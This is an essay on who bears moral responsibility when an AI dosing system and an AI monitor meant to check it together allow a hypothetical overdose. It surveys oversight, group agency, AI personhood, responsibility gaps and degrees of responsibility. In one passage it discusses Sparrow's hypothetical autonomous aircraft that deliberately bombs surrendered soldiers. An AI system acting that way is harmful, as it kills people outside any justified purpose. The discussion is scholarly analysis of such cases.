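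*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains how people can exercise control without watching. It uses an older analysis by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the results. The hypothetical monitor takes over the monitoring and some of the intervening. The hospital still has to plan, configure the system and learn from the results, and its failures are most likely to be in those tasks.

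Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to set out, before the machine starts, rules, values and conditions for calling a human, and to revise them after inspecting what it did. They distinguish several points where this can fail, each suggesting a different culprit. The invented hospital may never have specified that a tenfold dose must raise an alarm. It may have specified this, but a technician translated it into the wrong threshold. The monitor may not have followed a correct setting, or nobody may have inspected its log. A hospital has a fair claim to be in control if it sets the threshold deliberately and regularly checks some of the doses that passed without an alarm, but not if it leaves the default setting alone.

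### Blaming the nearest human

When the people with the most control are far away, blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of its operator.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. A junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The aircraft stalled, and its wings met the oncoming air at such an extreme angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning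 started again. Neither of the two pilots at the controls could feel what the other was doing with the stick. Airbus knew that ice could block the sensors on this model and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

The French investigators described a combination of causes, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish thinks certification rules encourage this focus on the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly and lose their skills when automation does most of the flying. No certificate covers how the pilot and the software work together, so if the software did what its certificate required, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

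The nurse in the hypothetical hospital could be in the same position. The monitor met its specification, since the company never promised that it would catch every error, and the hospital's rules put the nurse in charge of dosing. An investigator who checks each part of the system in turn will find that only the nurse failed to meet a written requirement. Blaming her on that basis would be unfair if the hospital gave her no practical way to check the doses.

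Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. The invented nurse resembles those technicians because no alarm sounded. She would be more likely to be blamed if an ambiguous alarm had gone off and newspapers had reported it the next morning.

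Some operators are still responsible, despite Elish's warning. If the nurse had switched off the alarm so that she could sleep, she would be responsible for the overdose. If she had switched it off after 50 false alarms in one night, she would share the blame with whoever chose the alarm's threshold and ignored her complaints.

### The hospital as an agent

The family may find that many people at the invented hospital made small mistakes, none of which seems as serious as the harm. The family could then blame the hospital itself, but this makes sense only if a hospital is something more than the people who work there.

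List argues that some organisations are agents in their own right. Social scientists explain what a firm or a state does by its goals and beliefs, as they do with a person, and they cannot explain it well otherwise. List takes this as a provisional reason to believe that such agents exist. A crowd of pedestrians does not qualify, because assigning it a purpose does not better explain its movements.

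List and Philip Pettit have also shown that a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. For example, three people on the hospital's safety committee might have to decide whether to switch on the dosing system and its monitor. They agree to do so only if the answers to three questions are all yes, and they take a majority vote on each.

| | Is the dosing system accurate enough? | Is the monitor independent enough? | Are there enough nurses? | Switch it on? |
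|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three committee members think that the pair of systems is unsafe, for different reasons, but the committee switches it on. Because the decision came from the committee's procedure and did not merely express the members' own opinions, it makes sense to hold the hospital responsible for having that procedure.

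The members are still partly to blame, because they could all see where the votes were leading and any of them could have objected. List would hold individuals responsible for what a group does if they knowingly carried out its decision, authorised it or designed the organisation. He treats the group's responsibility as additional to theirs. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that group responsibility cannot be reduced to individual responsibility, and that this supports making companies liable under civil and even criminal law.

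List's main example of the need for group responsibility is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Holding the company itself responsible might have avoided this. A court could have fined it or restricted its licence. These penalties suit a public hospital less well, because a fine leaves less money for patients. Orders to change its procedures and a public account of what went wrong may work better.

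### Commanders and regulators

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that military superiors can be morally responsible for what others do because they are in command. A commander may be unable to steer an autonomous weapon after launch, but she can decide whether to launch it. Himmelreich therefore rejects the view that such weapons create a responsibility gap because the commander has no control over whether they cause unjustified harm.

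The medical director of the hypothetical hospital has similar control, because she can switch the pair on or off. Unlike her, an officer commands soldiers who can refuse an unlawful order and deserve blame if they obey it. A human inspector hired to check the doses would share responsibility for any dose he carelessly let through. The monitor cannot share responsibility, so the director bears more of it if she replaces the inspector with a monitor.

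However, being in command is a poor ground for blame if the commander cannot understand what she commands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a proposal that autonomous weapons would remain under sufficient control if commanders followed existing targeting procedures. They reply that these procedures assume an understanding that they do not give the commander. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, has listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the laws of war in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. The hospital's director would face comparable questions about two products from two companies. She deserves blame if she approved them without trying to find the answers, but the board deserves it if it gave her the title without the staff or time to find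 them.

Both List's and Porter's accounts cover the regulator, because it authorised the products. The regulator can say that it assessed each product against the rules, using the companies' evidence, and that it had no power over how hospitals combined them. This is a reasonable defence of its approval of the invented dosing system, which a hospital might use alone. It is a weaker defence of its approval of the monitor. The regulator must have known that the monitor would be used to check another system, so an approval that neither named that system nor required a test of the two together left out the most important part of the monitor's use.

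The regulator does not necessarily share the blame for every failure of a product it approved. Patients may be better off if it approves an imperfect monitor quickly than if it requires the monitor to be tested with every dosing system on the market. The family's complaint is stronger if the regulator knew that suppliers often trained on the same records and still did not ask about it.

### Could the systems themselves be responsible?

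Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders made an early case for artificial moral agents in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). On their account, an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it acts. If such an agent can cause moral good or evil, it is a moral agent, whether or not it has a mind. They distinguished moral agency from moral responsibility, which they thought required more. A rescue dog can be the source of a good action, although nobody thinks it deserves moral praise. People could likewise censure a harmful program by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it, without holding it morally responsible.

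By this standard, the hypothetical monitor might count as a moral agent, as long as it keeps learning. But this would do little to help the family, who already know that the monitor contributed to the overdose and want to know whether anybody deserves blame for it. Modifying the monitor could protect the next patient. That is a good reason to do it, but it doesn't show that the monitor deserves blame, since the hospital would have the same reason to repair a faulty lift.

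List goes further and argues that AI systems could in principle bear responsibility, as companies can. He compares designers to parents, who shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. If a system is autonomous enough, its actions are its own, and the people around it may together bear less responsibility than a human would have borne for the same act. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit set out three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes.

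A hospital can meet these conditions, because its members can discuss whether a risk is right and change its policy. The invented monitor calculates a score and compares it with a threshold, but cannot consider whether the threshold is fair to patients. A more sophisticated monitor might produce arguments about fairness, but people could still dispute whether it understood them. Porter concludes that today's autonomous systems are not moral agents, but does not think this must always be so. If future systems acted out of concern for others, she would allow them a minimal share of responsibility alongside the people who delegated to them.

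The comparison with companies has another weakness, which List partly acknowledges. A company consists of people, whereas people normally only build and operate an AI system. Punishing a company therefore affects people who can change how it behaves, but a court could not count on the same effect from punishing the monitor.

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue against holding machines responsible, largely because machines do not respond to punishment. People respond to the law because they can suffer and because they value things like their jobs and their limited time, which is part of why officials can be held to account. Nobody has shown that a monitor dreads deletion, so there is no reason to expect the threat of it to make the monitor more careful.

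Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, avoid the dispute about minds. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society confers because this is useful, and they think it can confer them separately. An AI system could have the duty to pay for harm without the right to vote. Their model is a rule of maritime law that allows a court to arrest a ship. A ship's owner may be abroad or hide behind several companies, so the claimant sues the ship. If the owner does not settle the claim, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimant from the proceeds.

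Holding an AI system responsible can be useful even if the system does not mind being punished, which answers part of the objection about punishment. Arresting a ship, for example, gets the claimant paid and gives the owner a reason to appear in court. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it causes harm, there may be no person left to sue, but a court could seize its money or stop its software. They add that the system would need a stable identity, like a company's entry in a register, so that a court could find it.

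Owners might also use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability, as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017. In the invented case, the monitor company could have its monitor recognised as a separate legal person with no money and tell the family to sue the monitor. Schmitz and Bryson, who write about government offices, call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears in this way an "ethics sink". They think it results from design decisions, and want organisations to keep clear lines of human accountability and let staff verify that their AI systems work.

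Supporters of personhood can reply that the problem is lack of money, which a legislature could address by refusing to recognise any AI system without sufficient funds or insurance. List makes a related proposal for high-stakes uses, in which regulators would allow an autonomous system only if its makers engineered it as a moral agent or somebody agreed in advance to take over its liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, considers the moral agency requirement too onerous. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability can fill a gap only by relying on group responsibility, which must be justified separately.

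That reply is persuasive for the invented hospital. If an insurer or the monitor company will pay, the family can claim against them, and calling the monitor a person adds nothing. The case for personhood is stronger when a system has no owner. But even if the monitor's maker had gone out of business and the monitor kept running by itself, the hospital would still have chosen to rely on it every night. A court would need to treat the monitor as a person only if it wanted to reach money the monitor held, or if nobody had chosen to use the monitor.

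### Owing a response without being at fault

Suppose an investigation clears everyone at the hypothetical monitor company. Its engineers tested the product thoroughly, disclosed its limits and could not have discovered the weakness that harmed the patient. It would still seem wrong for them to feel no more involved in the overdose than bystanders would.

The philosopher Trystan Goetze uses the term "moral entanglement" for cases in which people are so closely connected to what another agent or process does that they ought to take responsibility for it, although they are not to blame. A parent whose small child breaks a neighbour's window should apologise and offer to repair it, even if no reasonable parent could have prevented the damage. In a 2022 paper, Goetze argued that computing professionals have a similar obligation to take responsibility for the systems they design. They may owe people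 harmed by a system an explanation, help, and an effort to prevent further harm.

Baum and colleagues reach a similar position by a different argument. They defend "strict moral answerability", a duty to give one's reasons to the people affected, whether or not one was at fault. They base this duty on having had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. It would fall on the engineers and on the hospital's managers, who decided how to use the pair. It would probably not fall on the nurse, who had no say in the arrangement, though she might still want to speak to the family.

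A duty to respond could burden people who did everything right, or let a company offer sympathy when it owes compensation. The burden is smaller if everyone understands that a person who answers for a harm is not admitting guilt. The misuse by companies is harder to prevent, because a company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible, and an apology costs much less than years of medical care. A duty to respond therefore cannot settle who should pay for the patient's treatment.

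## Can a harm occur for which nobody is fully responsible?

Suppose an investigation clears the monitor company and everyone else connected with the hypothetical overdose. They may all owe the family a response, but none deserves blame. Philosophers disagree about whether this can happen. The two best-known arguments that it can, by Matthias and Sparrow, concern a single machine and the people around it. Adding a second machine strengthens some of their premises and weakens others.

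### Matthias and the operating manual

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual condition that people must have both control and knowledge to be responsible. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, so operators who follow it can predict the results and are responsible for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same is true of a candle, although it has no written manual. If the owner burns the house down while using it normally, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

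Matthias argues that learning machines do not fit this scheme, for four reasons:

1. They change while in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do.
2. They make errors even if nobody built them badly, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to try things that fail.
3. People often cannot supervise them, because the machine has more information, works too fast, or would be pointless if an expert had to watch it.
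4. Society will not give them up, because simpler machines cannot do the same work.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that society must either blame people unjustly for things they could not control or accept that nobody is responsible.

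A monitor weakens the first premise if it follows fixed rules. Suppose the invented dosing system keeps learning, but the monitor blocks every dose above a fixed maximum per kilogram. Nobody can predict what the dosing system will propose, but a manual for the pair can state the largest dose that will reach a patient whose recorded weight is correct. If a larger dose gets through, the monitor is defective, and its manufacturer is responsible under Matthias's own rule. The monitor also weakens the second premise, because the dosing system can make such errors without harming anyone. But if the monitor learns too, no manual can describe the behaviour of either machine, and the first premise becomes stronger.

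A controlling machine makes the most difference to the third premise. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. He considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but rejects this because nobody would need the program if such experts were available. A monitor can check every result without an expert, but it does not provide a person to answer for the result, as the expert would have. A monitor also makes the fourth premise more plausible, because a hospital that would never trust the dosing system alone may be willing to use it with a monitor.

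The argument is weakest on what counts as knowledge. Manufacturers may know their machines' failure rates, as the invented monitor company does. Matthias replies in a footnote that statistics don't solve the problem, because even if 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, the next one may not. This is true if the question is whether anyone could have prevented a particular error, but somebody also decided that the error rate was acceptable. The programmers of the cancer program accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and Matthias treats this as a reason to excuse them, provided they made the program's limits clear. The invented hospital made the same kind of decision when it set the monitor's threshold, and the family could reasonably treat that decision as a reason to hold the hospital responsible.

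Some harms seem to leave a responsibility gap even though somebody is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter from 2025, gives the example of stepping in chewing gum on the pavement. Somebody dropped it and deserves a reprimand, but nobody knows who. In other cases, people know who is responsible but cannot hold them to account. Matthias has become concerned with such cases. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

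### Sparrow and the weapon that chooses its targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It has not mistaken them for anyone else, and it has a reason, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, but not one that justifies killing them. Sparrow considers who could stand trial for this and rules out each candidate:

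- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case those who used it anyway took over the responsibility. If the aircraft learns, it may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control.
- **The commanding officer** would be responsible if the aircraft were merely unpredictable, like artillery whose shells sometimes land off target. But if it really chooses its own targets, she would be answering for a choice that was not hers.
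- **The aircraft** cannot be responsible unless people can punish it, and they can punish it only if it can suffer in a way that would move them to sympathy.

Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war is just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers this the least respect that an army owes its enemies. He accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, but concludes that it would be wrong to use weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too immature to be responsible for what they do.

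Few monitors resemble the child soldiers in Sparrow's comparison. A monitor that compares a score with a threshold makes no choices in his sense, so the people who installed it remain responsible. It could even weaken his argument that the officer is not responsible. If it reliably stopped the aircraft from attacking anyone who had surrendered, she would be more like a gunner who knows how far a shell may stray. But a controlling system that picks targets and assigns them to other aircraft would be a second chooser between the officer and the attack. Sparrow's reasons for not holding the programmers, the officer or the machine responsible would then apply to that system as well.

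Armies may promise that a human will approve every attack, but Sparrow expects this to work only for a while, because combat is getting faster and the enemy can attack the communication links. He also thinks that the problem can remain even if a human has the last word. For example, a fighter pilot may have to decide whether to shoot based on a display on which an AI system has marked other aircraft as friends or enemies. If the system marks one wrongly, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. The nurse in the invented hospital depends on the monitor in the same way, except that she has to judge what it means when the monitor gives no alarm.

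The moral premise is less convincing outside war. A hospital gives drugs to help its patients, who may have agreed to a small risk. An overdose for which nobody is responsible does not show the contempt that Sparrow sees in killing enemies when nobody is responsible for their deaths. Even if he is right about weapons, it does not follow that hospitals should stop using dosing systems.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem because it distributes responsibility. This reply is less useful in the hypothetical hospital case, where the two companies and the hospital have no common superior.

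### Does the gap exist, and does it matter?

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, describe several philosophers who think the responsibility gap is overstated. Tigard denies that it exists, arguing that the ways people hold each other responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Köhler compares autonomous machines to trained dogs. People are responsible for how they use their dogs, and the hard cases are accidents. Königs doubts that it is clear when gaps occur or why they would matter morally.

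The comparison with accidents is the sceptics' best point. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a signal that takes 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. If the family in the invented case receives compensation, an explanation and evidence that the hospital has fixed the problem, they lack only somebody to blame, as does the family of a person killed by lightning.

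But the hypothetical hospital chose the threshold, whereas nobody chooses how often lightning strikes. If Porter is right that people deserve blame for imposing an unjustified risk, the overdose was an accident only if the hospital's choice was justified.

Some philosophers go further and hold that people who take such a risk must answer for the harm, even if the risk was reasonable. Taddeo and Blanchard call the decision to use an autonomous weapon a "moral gambit", in which people who know that the weapon might go wrong and use it anyway accept responsibility in advance. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that a tourist who takes sensible precautions is not responsible for being mugged, although she knew it could happen. This is a poor comparison, because the tourist mainly puts herself at risk while the hospital puts its patients at risk, and because the mugger can be blamed for the mugging.

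Their objection to Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015) is stronger. Champagne and Tonkens propose that people in prestigious positions agree beforehand to answer for what a machine does, even if nothing else connects them to its actions. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call this scapegoating. If the hypothetical hospital's medical director signed such an agreement, the family could approach her, and she might have to apologise and arrange compensation, but her signature would not show that she had done anything wrong.

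Hindriks and Veluwenkamp instead treat an error as an accident if the machine's overall risk is low enough for society to tolerate. If the risk is too high, they hold that people have failed to control the machine. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than his colleagues is still responsible when he does something wrong. They assume that somebody did something wrong, which is in dispute when a machine makes the error.

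In practice, an operator may not know the risk. Suppose society tolerates one harmful dose in 10,000. In the earlier calculation, the invented pair harmed one patient in 20,000 if its two systems failed independently, but one in 2,000 if they shared a weakness. A hospital that wrongly assumed independence could therefore believe it was well within the limit while exceeding it five times. Whether the overdose was an accident would then depend on whether the hospital should have tested the pair.

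Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's own solution is to hold the user responsible. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely, because it cannot recognise other people's rights or take the blame for violating them. It can only act on a right that its user lends it, so the user has to answer for what it does. Their solution is attractive for layered control, because the hospital remains responsible however many machines it uses. But it puts the burden on the party that may know least about how the machines work. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke expect it to encourage companies to make safer machines, presumably because users would demand them. A large hospital may be able to make such demands, but somebody who has bought one self-driving car probably cannot.

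The philosopher John Danaher has argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome when a choice is tragic, meaning that every option wrongs somebody and the person who decides carries the guilt. If a hospital had one dose of an antidote and two dying patients, a machine that chose between them could spare a doctor this burden. The hypothetical overdose is different because there was a right dose, and nobody had to be sacrificed. Choosing a threshold is closer to a tragic choice, since every setting will harm some patients. But the hospital can give reasons for its setting, and patients would lose the chance to dispute those reasons if managers left the choice to a machine to spare themselves the burden.

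### When a group leaves no member responsible

Gaps can also arise in groups of people. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees define a responsibility void as an outcome of people's interactions for which no one is responsible. They are sceptical of quick arguments that such voids exist. On their account, people are responsible for an outcome if they knowingly contributed to it and had a reasonable opportunity not to. A void therefore occurs only if every member of the group fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

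A standard test of this idea is a case like the three-person safety committee described earlier, whose question-by-question votes switched on a pair of systems that every member thought unsafe. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) notes that all the voters in such a case can point to their own consistent votes to suggest that they are not responsible. But any of them could have changed the result. The doctor, for example, thought the monitor was independent enough, but a false "no" on that question would have kept the pair switched off. Duijf and Van De Putte report that Braham and van Hees showed in 2011 that this kind of case contains no responsibility void if members are allowed to vote untruthfully. It is debatable whether they should be allowed to. An engineer whose job is to certify facts may have a duty not to lie about them, in which case she had no acceptable way to prevent the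 outcome.

Machines make responsibility voids easier to produce. Suppose the invented hospital gives a dose whenever two of its three checkers (the dosing system, the monitor and the nurse) approve it. The nurse objects to the tenfold dose, but the two machines outvote her. Two human colleagues who outvoted her would be responsible, but the machines can't be, and the nurse did what she could. To find anyone else responsible, the family has to look to the people who gave two machines a majority.

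Responsibility can also be fragmented, with different people responsible for different features of an outcome. In layered control, this is probably more common than a void. The dosing company may be responsible for the tenfold proposal, the monitor company for the poor detection of such errors, and the hospital for the threshold, with nobody responsible for the overdose as a whole. Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of situations, a group can be sure of avoiding voids only if it accepts fragmentation or lets one person dictate the outcome. A hospital that wants to avoid both therefore has a reason to let one person decide whether to use the pair of systems, though she would need to understand how the pair works.

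### The Accountability Horizon

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), a preprint, claims to prove mathematically that gaps are unavoidable in some groups of humans and machines. The proof starts from four axioms for dividing responsibility fairly. In the table, ρᵢ is member *i*'s share of responsibility, and CEᵢ is that member's causal effect on the outcome. κᵢ is the member's foresight, meaning the probability of the outcome given what the member did and knew at the time.

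| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only members who affected the outcome bear any responsibility for it. | If ρᵢ > 0, then CEᵢ > 0 |
| Foreseeability bound | No member's share is larger than that member's foresight. | ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ |
| Non-vacuity | At least one member bears a share above some minimum, τ. | ρᵢ ≥ τ for some *i*, with τ > 0 |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the whole. | Σρᵢ = 1 |

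The theorem applies only if a feedback loop includes at least one human and one machine. The invented hospital has had no such loop so far, because information passes from the dosing system to the monitor to the nurse and stops there. If an upgrade let the dosing system adjust its proposals to the nurse's reactions, all three would influence one another, and none could predict the result without predicting the others.

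Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the proportion of its actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. The second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. A machine that scores 0.9 on both has an autonomy of 0.81. If *a* is the autonomy of the least autonomous machine in the loop, they argue that nobody's foresight can exceed 1 − *a*. By the foreseeability bound, nobody's share can exceed this either, so the shares of *n* members add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if

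*a* > 1 − 1/*n*

With three members, the threshold is 2/3. If both machines in the invented hospital have an autonomy of 0.8, the nurse, the dosing system and the monitor can each bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility, which leaves 0.4 unassigned. If machines cannot bear responsibility at all, only the nurse's 0.2 can be assigned, and 0.8 is left over. On that view, some responsibility also goes unassigned well below the threshold. At an autonomy of 0.5, the theorem allows a complete division, but at least half of the responsibility has to go to the machines.

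Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random groups by computer and found a shortfall in exactly the groups where the theorem predicts one. They calculated the shortfall with the theorem's own formula, so this match was almost inevitable. They acknowledge that the exercise tests only whether the model is consistent, not whether it fits real systems.

### Problems with the theorem

The foreseeability bound is hard to accept. If a man shoots at a stranger from so far away that he has only a 1 in 20 chance of hitting her, and kills her, the bound implies that he bears at most 5 per cent of the responsibility for her death. Nobody would bear the rest, even though no autonomous machine was involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the bound by citing a legal principle that liability should match the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But that is different from the probability that the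 shot would hit her. Once the stranger is dead, it is practically certain that the gunman killed her, however unlikely he was to succeed.

Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed total, so a larger share for one person leaves less for the others. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that people who share responsibility for an outcome can each be fully responsible for it. If an engineer at the invented monitor company concealed a dangerous flaw, and a hospital manager ignored a warning about it, the engineer does not become half as guilty when the family finds out about the manager. In that case, the shares can add up to more than 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga support completeness by citing the legal rule of joint and several liability, but that rule fits Zimmerman's view better because each defendant may owe the full amount.

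In *Joint Responsibility Without Individual Control*, Bjornsson (2010) defends the related view that people can be jointly responsible for an outcome that none of them controlled individually. If he is right, we can't measure their joint responsibility by adding up what each of them could foresee or control alone.

The theorem also leaves out designers, managers and regulators, the people the family would most want to question. It concerns only outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, so outsiders bear no responsibility by definition. Tibebu and Shemtaga try to prove that every loop produces such an outcome because outsiders cannot change the rules by which its members respond to one another. But outsiders can change the inputs to those rules. The technician who set the monitor's threshold in the invented case was never part of the loop, but the threshold clearly affected the overdose,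 since the alarm might have sounded at a stricter setting.

The proof also contains a mistake. To show that nobody's foresight can exceed 1 − *a*, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the members have little information about what the machines will do, and conclude that the members must give the outcome a low probability. This does not follow. If nine doses out of ten led to mild nausea, a nurse could predict nausea with 90 per cent confidence without knowing anything about the machines. An inequality in the preprint's appendix allows for this, since it limits foresight to the outcome's ordinary frequency plus a term for the member's information, but the final bound leaves out the ordinary frequency without explanation.

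Rare outcomes cause the opposite problem. With a shared weakness, the invented nurse who hears no alarm should put the chance of harm at only about 1 in 2,000. Her share of the responsibility could then be no larger than that, however little autonomy the machines had. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a complete division is always possible below the threshold, but their argument assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1. The total may be far lower when nobody expected the harm. The threshold of 1 − 1/*n* therefore does not separate cases in which people can divide responsibility completely from those in which they cannot, even if one accepts all four axioms.

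Few real systems are likely to exceed the threshold. In a loop of three, both of a machine's scores must be above 2/3, which means that more than two thirds of its actions fall outside what its supervisor would approve. A hospital would switch off such a dosing system, and if it did not, the family could blame the hospital. Another part of the model defines the first score differently, as how often the machine follows its own policy, which could be harmless if that policy usually agrees with the supervisor. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's own medical example, the machine that determines the result has an autonomy of only 0.175.

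### What remains of the case for gaps

Without its threshold, the theorem is a more precise version of Matthias's worry. The more a machine acts on information that nobody else has, the less people can foresee what it will do. If blame depends on foreseeing the particular harm, nobody will be to blame for some harms. Tibebu and Shemtaga are right that records made for investigators do not change what people could have foreseen. Telling the invented nurse in advance which errors the monitor misses would help her foresee more, but a perfect log of the overdose would not.

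A true responsibility gap is possible, but two unpredictable machines aren't enough to create one. Suppose the two invented systems shared a weakness that no reasonable test would have revealed, the pair was safer than the pharmacists it replaced, and the hospital had honestly told its patients about the risk. On most accounts, nobody would deserve blame for the overdose, although Porter would still attribute it to the people who chose to rely on the machines. If any of these conditions fails, the family can question somebody about an earlier choice.

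Even when several people are to blame, their contributions may not add up to 100 per cent. Tibebu and Shemtaga attribute this to feedback loops, but it also happens without one. In the original version of the invented case, either the right dose or an alarm would have prevented the harm. Each system therefore made the whole difference between a healthy patient and an injured one, so their contributions add up to 200 per cent of the harm. Dividing responsibility by causal contribution requires a rule for such cases.

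## How can each party's share be calculated?

The simplest rule is the but-for test, under which a party caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without that party's actions. The dosing system and the monitor in the invented hospital both meet this test, but the test only identifies causes and doesn't determine each party's share.

The but-for test also fails when more errors occurred than were needed to cause the harm. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021), in *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, adapt a puzzle about a traveller in the desert. One companion poisons the water in his canteen, another empties it, and he dies of thirst. The two companions together killed him, but neither meets the test, because he would have died of thirst without the poisoning and of poison if the canteen had not been emptied.

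Monitors can produce the same puzzle. Suppose the hypothetical hospital buys three monitors and gives a dose whenever at least two of them approve it. All three approve the tenfold dose. If one had objected, the other two would still have let the dose through, so none of the monitors is a but-for cause, and each maker can say that its product made no difference.

### Degrees of responsibility

Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with such cases by letting the investigator change what other parties did before asking whether a party's own conduct would have been decisive. If *k* is the smallest number of changes needed to make it decisive, then

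degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

A party whose conduct was decisive as things stood has *k* = 0 and scores 1, while a party that was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote could decide the result, so *k* = 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six who voted for the winner scores 1.

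The table applies the formula to three designs of the invented hospital's safeguards. In each, the dosing system proposes the tenfold dose and every monitor approves it.

| Design | Dosing system | Each monitor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two monitors, either of which can block the dose | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Three monitors, two approvals are enough | 1 | 1/2 | 2.5 |

With two monitors, an objection from either would have stopped the dose, so each was decisive. With three, one other monitor would have to object before a given monitor's objection could stop the dose, so *k* = 1. The dosing system scores 1 in every design, because the right dose would always have prevented the harm.

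These degrees are not shares, as their sums show. This is consistent with Zimmerman's view that several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, but it does not help an insurer who has to split a bill. The degrees also depend on things a party did not choose. A monitor that approves the tenfold dose makes the same error in all three designs, yet its degree of responsibility halves when the hospital introduces majority voting. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

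Suppose two monitors can each block a dose alone, and both block a correct dose of an antibiotic. The patient would have received the drug only if both had let it through, so each scores 1/2 for this bad intervention, compared with 1 for a missed intervention. Adding a second monitor therefore lowers the first one's score for bad interventions, even though two monitors will probably block more correct doses than one would.

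Engineers can use the same arithmetic before anything goes wrong. If both monitors would catch a real overdose, each has a degree of 1/2 for the patient's safety, meaning the patient is still safe if one breaks down. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest using such degrees to measure how well a system survives failures.

### What the investigator may imagine

The order of events complicates the calculation. Suppose the first monitor in the hypothetical hospital blocks the antibiotic, so the dose never reaches the second monitor, which would also have blocked it. Under the but-for test, the first monitor does not count as a cause of the missed dose, because the patient would have gone without the drug anyway.

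Chockler and Halpern discuss a case with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's breaks it before Billy's arrives. They use a definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl that lets the investigator hold intermediate events fixed as they actually happened. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If the investigator holds that fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so Suzy's throw was a cause and Billy's was not. By the same reasoning, the first monitor deprived the patient of the drug and the second did not.

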